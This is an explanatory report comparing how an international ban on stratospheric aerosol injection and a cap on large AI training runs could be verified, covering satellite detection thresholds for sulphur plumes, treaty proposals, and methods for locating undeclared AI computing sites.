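# Verifying a solar geoengineering ban compared with verifying limits on AI training

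## What would the two bans forbid, and what does it mean to verify them?

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting sunlight into space to cool the Earth. Its most widely discussed form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would put sulphur dioxide or fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI training is the large computation that gives an artificial intelligence model its abilities. Some scholars and campaigners want governments to forbid each of these by international agreement, at least above some size. Any government that signed such an agreement would want to know whether the others were cheating.

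Sulphur in the stratosphere drifts over many countries, so the natural way to check an SAI ban is to measure the open air. A training run happens inside a building, so checking a limit on training means finding the large computing sites and then establishing what their operators run on them. No government has had to do either, because neither international ban exists. No published study seems to compare the two problems, so comparisons rest on inference from separate literatures. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) comes about as close as any, listing AI next to geoengineering among the "disruptive technologies" whose harms lawyers try to prevent in advance.

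### How SAI works

The stratosphere begins about 8 kilometres up near the poles and about 17 kilometres up in the tropics. Almost no rain forms there, so a particle that would wash out of the lower air within days can stay aloft for a year or so. Most proposals would release sulphur dioxide (SO2), a gas, at around 20 kilometres. Airliners cruise at little more than half that height, which is why Gupta and colleagues refer to "special aircraft".

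Over the following weeks the gas reacts with hydroxyl radicals, short-lived molecular fragments that sunlight helps to produce, and turns into sulphuric acid. The acid takes up water and condenses into droplets a few tenths of a micrometre across. These droplets, the sulphate aerosol, are about the right size to scatter visible light, sending some of it back to space. Winds carry them round the globe within weeks and towards the poles over months, until they sink into the lower air and rain washes them out.

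Researchers measure the material in teragrams (1 Tg is a million tonnes) of either sulphur or sulphur dioxide (SO2). Sulphur makes up half the mass of SO2, so 1 Tg of sulphur is equivalent to about 2 Tg of SO2.

The best natural evidence of how much cooling a given mass of SO2 produces is the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which threw roughly 15 Tg SO2 into the stratosphere. The Earth's surface cooled by about half a degree Celsius over the next year or so. A single pulse fades before the oceans have time to respond fully, so a steady supply cools more per tonne. Climate models commonly give something like 10 Tg SO2 a year for each degree of sustained cooling, or about 1 Tg SO2 a year for a tenth of a degree. These figures are rough, since the models disagree by a factor of two or so. Cooling per tonne also falls as the dose grows, because extra sulphur enlarges the existing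 droplets, and larger droplets reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner.

Because the droplets keep falling, the flights have to continue, and Gupta and colleagues describe spraying over several generations. A state that wanted to change the climate this way would need a fleet flying for years, so it could not do it in a single secret operation. If the flights stopped abruptly, the warming they had suppressed would return quickly.

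### How AI training works

A modern AI model is a collection of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions to trillions of them in the biggest models. Training sets their values. The computer takes a batch of data, typically text, and calculates the model's prediction for each next fragment of a word. It then measures how wrong the predictions were, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Later stages that reward the model for solving problems adjust the same weights and also count as training. Running the finished model for users, called inference, doesn't change the weights.

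All of this is arithmetic, and the total number of operations is the training compute, which engineers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a simple model of the usual kind there is a handy approximation:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{fragments of text}$$

Training takes six operations per weight for each fragment, two for the guess and four for the correction. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 1.7 trillion fragments therefore takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP.

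AI chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of these multiplications in parallel. People usually measure a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second in good working conditions. The total compute is the number of chips times their speed times how long they run, so a thousand H100s would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP. A hundred would take about four months.

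Most proposals to limit AI training cap compute, because outsiders can't see a calculation but can count the chips it runs on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that verification is practical because these chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. At the 2025 prices they give, an H100 chip cost around 30,000 dollars.

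The weakness of a compute limit is that compute is only a proxy for the capability of the resulting model. Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so the same $10^{24}$ FLOP produces a stronger model each year. By contrast, a tonne of SO2 at a given height and latitude will scatter about as much light in 2036 as it would today.

### The legal position on SAI in December 2026

No binding global treaty forbids SAI. The closest thing to one is a non-binding 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States never joined. The decision asks that geoengineering not take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have considered the risks, but it exempts small studies in controlled settings. A separate treaty prohibits military or other hostile use of environmental modification, but it would not cover a government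 that sprayed sulphur and said it wanted to cool the planet.

Campaigners want something much stronger, an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering, which more than 490 academics and 1,900 civil society organisations had backed by 2024. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom belong to the campaign, find no ready-made blueprint but see a possible model in the 1997 landmine treaty, which a small group of states and activists pushed through despite opposition from powerful countries.

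"Non-use" of solar geoengineering would forbid more than deployment, which matters a great deal for verification. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises a legal analysis, published in November, that calls for no development of the technology, no outdoor experiments and no deployment, but would leave ordinary atmospheric research unrestricted. Its reasoning is that precaution requires evidence of acceptable risk before an activity goes ahead, and that only full-scale deployment could supply that evidence. A United Nations Environment Programme working paper from May 2026 started from a similar assessment, that the technique is not currently viable, but favoured more research under global oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* also opposes bans on research, on the ground that responsible institutions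 should investigate the drawbacks of these technologies as well as the benefits.

The non-use camp is right that small tests have limits, since releasing a few kilograms of sulphur cannot show what a few million tonnes would do to the monsoon. Small tests can still be informative about some processes, such as how droplets form in a plume. A ban on development would cover aircraft that are still being designed, which leave nothing in the air for a verifier to measure.

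Some national and state governments have already moved to ban solar geoengineering. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit experiments, after an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide there. Tennessee passed the first US state ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law also requires public airports to report aircraft carrying solar geoengineering equipment. These laws bind people within one jurisdiction, where police and courts can demand records. They offer little help when the suspect is another government, which is the case a treaty would have to handle.

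International talks made no progress on the issue in late 2026. The UN climate conference in Antalya closed on 22 November without agreeing its main decision, though its draft text acknowledged that warming will probably pass 1.5°C within a few years. Supporters of SAI think the world might need it in that situation. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), published the same month, describes states and companies pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage while governance lags. On 3 December, Kushnir (2026) wrote in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that the world has still not decided whether to use the technology at all.

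### The legal position on AI training in December 2026

No treaty limits AI training either. Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, impose duties on developers whose models use more than a stated amount of training compute, but they do not forbid the training.

The most detailed proposal for banning large AI training runs is a draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a probable cause of human extinction. The draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for a range of smaller ones. The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how their owners use them.

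The draft also restricts research. Better algorithms would otherwise let developers train more capable models without exceeding the compute cap, so the coalition would forbid work that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Its checks on research include interviews and whistleblowers. Much of the draft concerns verification because the parties would not trust one another, and the MIRI team wants the United States and China each to be able to confirm compliance independently. The team thinks the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but says the political will does not exist.

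Many people in the AI industry called for action in 2026, but few called for a ban. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said the world lacks such tools. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Later that month the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

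He returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he now wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, and to let regulators block training or release. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. That would change the verifier's job, because an inspector can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, but nobody can establish how capable a model is without access to test it. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed similar limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

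Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, reports no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. It also includes an objection from David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, that such rules are regulatory capture because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups can't. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that lawmakers are negotiating to add closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. This would be an export control, and few people discuss it as verification, but it is the nearest measure to it so far because the location of chips is the first thing MIRI's coalition would need to know.

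Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would hold the dialogue by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, set out before the presidents met in Shenzhen: avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and opening a direct channel for serious incidents. Bessent said afterwards that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither these aims nor that agreement limits training. On 19 November, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of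 globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promises to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Its four guardrails concern human control, openness about risks, independent checking and public benefit, and do not include a ceiling on compute.

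### What verifying a ban involves

Monitoring means collecting observations, and verification means judging from them whether a party is following the rule. The observations may come from national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence methods that a state uses without the watched party's consent. They may also come from cooperative measures, such as declarations and inspections, which need that consent.

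How good the judgement can be depends on how three sizes compare, which is easier to see in an invented case than in either real one. Two villages share a lake with a surface of one square kilometre. They agree that neither will pump from it, except for up to 300 cubic metres of household water a month. This amount is the legal limit, the size at which a rule starts to forbid an activity or require reporting it. The agreement is meant to protect trout, which spawn on a ledge ten centimetres under the surface. Someone would have to pump 100,000 cubic metres to dry out the ledge within a month. This amount is the significant violation, the smallest breach that would defeat the purpose of the rule.

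The villagers monitor the water level with a gauge on a post. Rain and evaporation also change the level, so the villagers can be confident of cheating only when it falls by more than a centimetre in a month, which corresponds to 10,000 cubic metres. That is the detection threshold, meaning the smallest activity that a given method would reliably detect within a stated time.

A farmer who takes 5,000 cubic metres a month breaks the rule undetected but doesn't harm the trout. Taking enough to harm them would lower the water by ten times the smallest drop the villagers can detect. If the ledge were only half a centimetre under the surface, a significant violation would start at 5,000 cubic metres, but the gauge would be no more sensitive. A village could take 8,000, kill the trout and attribute the reading to ordinary weather. Lowering the legal limit to zero would not help. The villages would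 need a better gauge or another way to detect withdrawals.

So a rule is checkable when

$$D(T) < V$$

where $V$ is the significant violation and $D(T)$ is the detection threshold for a method that takes time $T$. The legal limit does not appear. It can sit far below $D$, as it does at the lake, and the rule still does its work. But $T$ has to be short enough for somebody to act: if the eggs hatch or die within two weeks, a monthly reading comes too late.

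In the lake example, attribution means working out who pumped the water, since the gauge shows only the water level. A hidden pump in the reeds corresponds to an undeclared facility, which for AI is a computing site that the verifiers do not know about. A household pump that runs all night to irrigate a field corresponds to an undeclared use, which for AI is a forbidden computation at a site they do know about.

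For SAI, $V$ depends on the purpose of the ban. If governments only want to stop anyone from altering the climate, a breach becomes significant at around a teragram of SO2 a year. If they share the Amsterdam group's aim of preventing development altogether, one outdoor experiment with a few kilograms is a significant breach. $V$ is then smaller by a factor of a hundred million or more, so a method that easily verifies the first ban may be useless for the second.

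Nobody knows $V$ for AI. Scher and colleagues concede that no one can say what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set their legal limit low. Better algorithms lower $V$ over time, so a verification system that satisfies the condition when the parties sign may fail it a few years later, even if all its equipment still works.

Late discovery is also harder to remedy with AI training than with SAI. Sulphate droplets fall out within a year or two, so governments that catch an SAI programme in its early months can still undo most of its effect by stopping the flights. The owner of a trained model can copy the file and keep using it after inspectors have closed the site where it was trained, so there is much less room for a slow verification method.

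## How small an aerosol injection could outsiders detect, and how soon?

An injection of sulphur dioxide is easiest to detect in the first days, while the gas is still concentrated in a plume, and again many months later, when enough droplets have built up to dim sunlight measurably around the globe. In between, the gas has thinned out and the droplet layer is still faint. The smallest detectable injection therefore depends on whether an observer measures gas or droplets, and on how long the observer can wait.

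Researchers quote injection rates in teragrams of sulphur a year, which hides how much an operator would have to move each day. A rate of 1 Tg S a year, or 2 million tonnes of SO2, works out at:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000\ \text{tonnes}}{365\ \text{days}} \approx 5{,}500\ \text{tonnes of SO}_2\ \text{a day}$$

That is close to what the smelters at Norilsk in Arctic Russia emitted when they were the world's largest industrial source of SO2. The table applies the same arithmetic to other rates. It assumes 25 tonnes a flight, a plausible load for a purpose-built aircraft at 20 kilometres, and, as a rough rule, 10 Tg of SO2 a year for each degree of cooling.

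| Tg S a year | Tg SO2 a year | Tonnes of SO2 a day | Flights a day | Eventual cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 270 | 11 | 0.01°C |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2,700 | 110 | 0.1°C |
| 1 | 2 | 5,500 | 220 | 0.2°C |
| 2 | 4 | 11,000 | 440 | 0.4°C |
| 5 | 10 | 27,000 | 1,100 | 1°C |

### From plume to global layer

The gas leaves the aircraft as a narrow trail. Turbulence in the wake mixes it within minutes, and winds then stretch it into a streak that grows to regional size over days and weeks. Scientists understand this spreading poorly. Reflective, a non-profit that plans research on SAI, says that uncertainty about mixing and dilution could throw off estimates of the cooling by a factor of two or more, because dilution affects how large the droplets grow.

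Roughly two-thirds of the injected SO2 turns into sulphuric acid within about a month. SO2 absorbs ultraviolet and infrared light at characteristic wavelengths, so instruments can identify it while it lasts. Once it has converted, observers have to look for the acid droplets, either through the sunlight they block and scatter or through their infrared signature. Most visible-light instruments can detect more haze than usual but can't identify what it is made of.

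People on the ground would be poor at detecting an injection by eye. In *Under a not so white sky*, Lemon, Keith and Albers (2025) simulated how cloudless skies would look through light, typical and heavy air pollution, and compared the changes in colour and brightness with the smallest differences people could detect in experiments. They considered sulphate that would cut the energy reaching the Earth by 2 watts per square metre, enough to offset about half the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. They found that it would whiten the midday sky too little for about half of the world's population to detect, and that most other people probably wouldn't notice unless they were very observant and had colour samples to compare. The glow around the sun would grow larger and brighter, and twilight would change the most, but Lemon and colleagues could not estimate how many people would notice these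 effects.

*Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments* (Lange, Niemeier and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model result that a programme on that scale would take about 10 Tg of sulphur a year, or 55,000 tonnes of SO2 a day. Even so, many people could live under it for years without noticing anything unusual in the midday sky.

### Measuring the droplets

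Lange and colleagues asked whether the kind of satellite instrument already in orbit could detect a programme five or ten times smaller. They chose solar occultation, in which an instrument measures how much the edge of the atmosphere dims the sun as it rises or sets. The line of sight runs sideways through hundreds of kilometres of the stratosphere, so even a very thin haze blocks a measurable share of the light. They modelled the instrument on SAGE III on the International Space Station, which observes about 15 sunrises and 15 sunsets a day between 70°S and 70°N.

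Nobody has injected sulphur on this scale, so the study is a simulation. The team used a climate model to simulate 15 years of continuous SO2 release at about 19 kilometres over one spot on the Equator, once at 1 Tg S a year and once at 2 Tg S a year. They then calculated how much green light (520 nanometres) an occultation instrument would have received, and derived an aerosol profile from that, as an analyst would with real data. To estimate the error in the profile, they altered the assumed ozone and pressure by 2% each, the temperature by 2 degrees and the instrument's pointing by 100 metres, and added measurement noise. The combined error at the injection height was between 3% and 10% in January, depending on latitude, but reached 47% at 85°S in July.

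A signal larger than this error could still be natural, since the amount of aerosol in the stratosphere varies anyway. Lange and colleagues therefore took satellite measurements from 2002 to 2004 and calculated the mean optical depth $\bar{\tau}$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ for different latitudes and months. Optical depth describes how much light the layer removes, and a value of 0.01 means about 1% of a vertical beam. They counted an injection as detectable only if

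$$|\tau - \bar{\tau}| > 2\sigma$$

If the natural variation follows a bell curve, a clean stratosphere exceeds the upper limit by chance in about one month out of 44. A verifier who applied the test every month at one latitude would get a false alarm every three or four years.

Lange and colleagues averaged years 12 to 15 of the simulation, after the aerosol layer had stabilized. They found that both injection rates produced optical depths in the hundredths, well above the two-sigma detection limit, which was in the thousandths. They conclude that detection is very likely at every latitude and in both months (January and July) they examined.

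In the first month of injection at 1 Tg S a year, the signal exceeded the measurement error only between about 10°S and 14°N, and even there it stayed within natural variation. An operator could therefore release around 170,000 tonnes of SO2 in that month without this method reliably detecting it. Lange and colleagues infer that a smaller programme would also go undetected in its first month.

They didn't test when between the first month and the settled state the signal would emerge. A simple model gives a rough idea. If a droplet stays aloft for a year on average, the layer grows as

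$$B(t) = r\,L\,(1 - e^{-t/L})$$

where $B$ is the mass of sulphur in the layer, $r$ is the injection rate and $L$ is the one-year lifetime. After one month the layer has reached 8% of its final mass, after six months 39% and after two years 86%, which fits the two years that the layer took to settle in the simulation. Suppose the final signal is somewhere between three and ten times the two-sigma limit. The layer then has to reach between a tenth and a third of its final mass, which takes between five weeks and five months. Adding a month for the gas to convert gives a detection time of roughly two to six months. This is only an estimate, and it assumes that the operator starts at the full rate.

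The real threshold may be worse than the simulated one. The stratosphere was unusually quiet from 2002 to 2004, but eruptions and wildfire smoke have repeatedly disturbed it since. SAGE III also takes few measurements, averaging only about 20 in a January and 30 in a July at tropical latitudes.

The lowest rate in the study, 1 Tg S a year, is about 2 Tg of SO2, twice the rate at which a breach of an SAI ban starts to matter for the climate. The steady-state margin suggests that half the study's lowest rate would be detectable too, but the study doesn't establish this. Lange and colleagues describe 1 Tg S a year as having no significant climatic effect. But they also quote a range of 8 to 16 Tg of SO2 a year for each degree of cooling, which implies that 1 Tg S a year would cool the Earth by between an eighth and a quarter of a degree. A government might well consider that significant if its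 country's rainfall changed.

An operator could also avoid sulphur. *Detectability of solid particle injections into the stratosphere* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise for 5 Tg a year of alumina or calcite, minerals that reflect sunlight and absorb less of the Earth's heat than sulphate does. An occultation instrument could distinguish both from natural variation. One of the journal's referees objected that the study tried only one injection rate and one set of instrument settings, asked for an actual detection limit, and questioned the use of quiet years as the baseline. The result still matters for verification, because solid particles give off no SO2 and anyone who relied on detecting the gas would miss them.

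An injection programme can also be too large for some satellites to measure fully. Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the zero transmission problem in satellite solar occultation measurements*, found that high emission rates can block nearly all the sunlight that travels sideways through the layer to the satellite, so the instrument can't measure the lower part of the layer. The programme would still be hard to hide, because a sudden loss of signal would be conspicuous, and after the Pinatubo eruption the satellite in use at the time still returned data from above about 24 kilometres.

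### Catching the gas early

Faster detection has to rely on measuring the SO2 gas. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, studied CAIRT, a proposed European satellite that would have measured both SO2 and sulphate droplets. Like SAGE III, it would have looked sideways at the edge of the atmosphere, but it would have recorded infrared light emitted by the air, so it would not have needed to wait for a sunrise or sunset. It would have covered a strip 300 to 500 kilometres wide on each of about 15 orbits a day.

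The team took an existing climate simulation in which SAI begins in 2034 and grows slowly, and calculated what CAIRT would have measured in the first two months. In the April preprint of their article, which *Atmospheric Measurement Techniques* published after review in October, they report that the simulated releases up to the end of February totalled no more than 200 tonnes of SO2. One stretch of a single orbit passed over 0.5 tonnes near 15°S and 3.4 tonnes near 15°N. From the simulated measurements, Sellitto and colleagues estimated 0.4 and 3.1 tonnes, and placed the gas at the right latitudes and heights. The southern plume was close to CAIRT's detection limit. Later in the simulated year, CAIRT also tracked the droplets as they spread around the globe and towards the poles, with errors of no more than about 10% inside the plume.

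The 3.4 tonnes is the amount of gas inside one strip of the atmosphere, part of a total release that could have been as large as 200 tonnes. It doesn't prove that CAIRT could spot a single 3-tonne release anywhere on Earth. An isolated 3-tonne release would leave much less gas to find, and CAIRT would have to pass over it before it dispersed. A referee of the preprint of *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding* complained that the manuscript kept calling the scenarios "weak" or "very weak" without giving the injection rates.

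Sellitto and colleagues also say that CAIRT would detect a release "within hours to a few days", but their simulation doesn't really test this, because it used monthly averages of the gas and so contained no plume that was a few hours old. The orbits alone suggest that days are more realistic than hours. Fifteen orbits a day would cross the Equator 30 times, and strips of 300 to 500 kilometres would cover 9,000 to 15,000 of its 40,000 kilometres. On any given day CAIRT would miss most new plumes in the tropics, though it would probably cross a plume that lasted for several days.

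The European Space Agency did not select CAIRT for flight, so none of this helps a verifier today. Sellitto and colleagues find each alternative inadequate for detecting small early releases. SAGE III measures well but passes over any given place too rarely. Instruments that record sunlight scattered at the edge of the atmosphere have better coverage but noisier measurements. Satellite lidars, which send down laser pulses and time the echoes, can detect faint layers but can't identify what is in them. Infrared instruments that look straight down can identify SO2 and sulphate but give little information about their height, which makes a thin layer in the stratosphere hard to isolate. Several satellites that observe the stratosphere will also stop working within a few years.

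Li and Boucher (2026) describe similar gaps in *Satellite and Model Data to Inform Solar Radiation Modification Techniques*, a report for the European Space Agency. The report presents the same CAIRT simulation, so it does not independently support the tonne figures. They add that nobody currently monitors stratospheric aerosol continuously, worldwide and in fine detail, and that natural variation in the background would make a small local increase hard to detect. A new lidar satellite called LUCE may help, but its designers don't expect it to launch before 2035.

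Li and Boucher expect that an outdoor SAI experiment might release a few hundred kilograms of SO2, and a balloon can carry a few kilograms. CAIRT was already near its detection limit at half a tonne within one strip, so it would probably have missed tests this small too. To enforce a ban on all outdoor experiments, a verifier would need information from sources other than satellites.

### Finding a full-sized programme

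Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, worked out how much material an operator would need to have discernible climate effects across borders, and proposed two ways civilians in an uninvolved country could detect such a programme. Satellites that already monitor SO2 from individual industrial sites could detect the plumes shortly after release, and observers could spot the aircraft. Smith and colleagues conclude that either method would reveal the programme long before it affected the climate, but accept that someone could easily carry out a small experiment in secret.

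A rough calculation shows why the satellites would need to detect the plume soon after release. If a modern ultraviolet instrument needs about 10 kilograms of SO2 above each square kilometre to detect a stratospheric plume in a single pass, one day's release at 1 Tg S a year, 5,500 tonnes of SO2, would stay above that level until it had spread over 550,000 square kilometres, about the area of France. With a conversion time of a month, around 165,000 tonnes would be aloft as gas at any time. Spread evenly over the tropics within 15 degrees of the Equator, this would be little more than 1 kilogram per square kilometre, far too little for the instrument to detect. At this release rate, a satellite that passes every day would have many chances to detect plumes while they were fresh, but almost none once they were old.

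An operator might try to hide the gas by spreading it thinly from the start. A 25-tonne load falls below 10 kilograms per square kilometre once it covers 2,500 square kilometres, such as a strip 5 kilometres wide and 500 kilometres long, which an aircraft could lay down in less than an hour. This would make a few flights harder to detect. At 220 flights a day, however, the strips would start to overlap, and analysts could average measurements along a strip or over many days to detect a faint signal. Spreading the gas would delay detection of a programme this large, but seems unlikely to prevent it.

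Outsiders could also spot the aircraft. Innovation Toronto reposted the press text on a 2018 study by Wake Smith, the first author of the 2026 article, and the economist Gernot Wagner. They concluded that a programme to halve the growth in human-caused warming influence, by delivering sulphates to an altitude of about 20 kilometres, would be "unlikely to remain secret". It would start with eight purpose-built aircraft making about 4,000 flights in the first year, and grow to nearly 100 aircraft and 60,000 flights a year by the fifteenth. Very few aircraft fly that high, and thousands of flights a year by airliner-sized planes would be hard to explain as anything else.

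That argument is weaker if the operator doesn't need special aircraft. *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft* (Duffey, Henry and colleagues, 2025) found that large jets already in service could reach the stratosphere near the poles, where it begins much lower. SciTechDaily's *Geoengineering Goes Polar* reports the study's estimate that releasing 12 million tonnes of SO2 a year at about 13 kilometres, in the spring and summer of each hemisphere, would cool the planet by about 0.6°C. This method is about a third as effective per tonne as a release at higher altitude nearer the Equator.

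Scaled proportionally, a tenth of a degree of cooling would take 2 million tonnes of SO2 a year, or about 5,500 tonnes a day. A Boeing 777 freighter, the type SciTechDaily mentions, can carry about 100 tonnes, so 55 flights a day would be enough. Many cargo airports handle more than that, and someone watching the sky would have little reason to suspect these aircraft. The tanks and sulphur deliveries would be harder to disguise on the ground. Satellites could also detect the programme more easily, because low-altitude injection takes about three times as much SO2 as high-altitude injection for the same cooling. Smith is a co-author of this study too, which suggests that he considers the two findings compatible.

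### How far the two studies disagree

Sellitto and colleagues write that existing satellites can't detect illegal SAI experiments, while Smith and colleagues write that satellites already in orbit could detect covert SAI. They disagree mostly because they consider releases of different sizes. The programme simulated in the CAIRT study released at most 200 tonnes in its first two months, while a programme at 1 Tg S a year would release about 320,000 tonnes in the same time, some 1,600 times as much. Both teams think a small test would escape today's satellites.

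Sellitto and colleagues disagree more seriously with Smith and colleagues about satellites that look straight down. Sellitto and colleagues rate these instruments lower because they measure the gas's height poorly. They also warn that occultation instruments and lidars pass too infrequently to detect even larger injections quickly, and the failure that Lange and colleagues found in the first month supports that warning. But Smith and colleagues use neither occultation nor lidar. Their method measures the SO2 before it turns into droplets, and a verifier can raise an alarm without knowing the gas's height if a large amount appears where it shouldn't be. Height matters more when the plume lies over a volcano or an industrial region, where the gas might have an ordinary source. For programmes large enough to change the climate, Smith and colleagues have the stronger case, since Sellitto and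 colleagues tested no injections near that size.

It is less clear whether outsiders would detect a programme that started small and grew slowly. In its first year, the 2018 fleet would make 4,000 flights of 25 tonnes each, delivering about 100,000 tonnes, or 270 tonnes a day. That is far above the releases in the CAIRT simulation but a twentieth of the lowest rate Lange and colleagues tested. The gas from a single day would stay above 10 kilograms per square kilometre until it covered 27,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium, so a satellite passing daily might detect it if someone was checking the data for that region.

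No study has measured how the detection threshold varies across this range. Reflective agrees with Smith and colleagues that SAI large enough to matter for the climate would probably be detected. But its research plan still calls for an estimate of the smallest injection that current and near-future instruments could detect at each place and time of year. The threshold of today's satellites lies somewhere between a couple of hundred tonnes over two months and several thousand tonnes a day.

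## How small a forbidden AI training effort could outsiders detect?

Satellites can measure sulphur dioxide, the substance that an SAI ban would forbid, but a training run gives off no such substance. It produces heat, uses electricity and leaves purchase records, as does a data centre used only to answer customers' questions.

Outsiders therefore have to find undeclared facilities and also detect undeclared use of the sites they already know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate goals for a verifier. Large sites are much easier to find than small ones, but finding a site of any size does little to show what its chips are computing.

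### What a computing site gives off

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip comes out as heat. Nvidia's server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which is roughly the output of a small fan heater. Operators pack the servers close together so that the chips can exchange data very quickly. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that this makes the sites exceptional in how much power they use in a small volume. Removing the heat takes a lot of cooling equipment, and much of it has to stand outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it.

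The site also needs electricity from the grid or its own generators, and its load is high and barely changes between day and night. Chip purchases leave records too. At the 2025 price of about $30,000 for an H100, a thousand chips cost $30 million and a hundred thousand cost $3 billion, which is hard to leave out of a company's accounts. People also have to build and run the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart, estimates that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing. An intelligence agency could notice if some of them changed jobs and stopped publishing.

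From these signs, outsiders can learn a lot about a site whose owner isn't hiding it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its directory of data centres, estimates the capacity of Google's site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and the power of its computing equipment at 237 megawatts. Epoch AI based these figures on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on which chips were available. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining sources like this, because outsiders can't rely only on permits and company publications.

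The same entry lists Google DeepMind as the site's user, but marks this as "speculative". If Epoch AI can't be sure who uses a site that Google openly owns, it has little chance of knowing what the site is used for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much.

No outward sign distinguishes training from serving users, because both happen on the same equipment. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report notes that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so someone has to check a state's claim that it uses its chips only for inference. Chip invoices and cooling towers would look the same in either case, and the same engineers often work on both.

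Steady electricity demand does little to distinguish a training run from other uses. Training continues overnight while customers sleep, but a steady load is normal for data centres in general, as well as for cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and factories that run around the clock. Outsiders can, however, estimate a site's capacity, which puts a ceiling on how much training it could have done.

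### Finding an undeclared site

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked how far this ceiling would help. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping watched sites from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to watched sites, and finding the capacity that already exists outside the system. They conclude that as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the first job to become impossible.

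They examined sites of four sizes. The table summarises their assessment of each method, assuming nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Method | Access needed | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Reliable | Reliable | Weak | No distinctive sign |
| Photographs from aircraft | Permission to overfly | Reliable | Reliable | Weak | No distinctive sign |
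| Electricity records | Cooperation of the utility | Large load, not specific to AI | Noticeable load, not specific to AI | Blends in with ordinary businesses | No distinctive sign |
| Purchase records, permits and informants | Varies with the source | Most traces | Many traces | Fewer traces | Fewest traces |

Satellites are good at detecting sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents because the cooling equipment is very large for the building. Such a site has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, which takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual.

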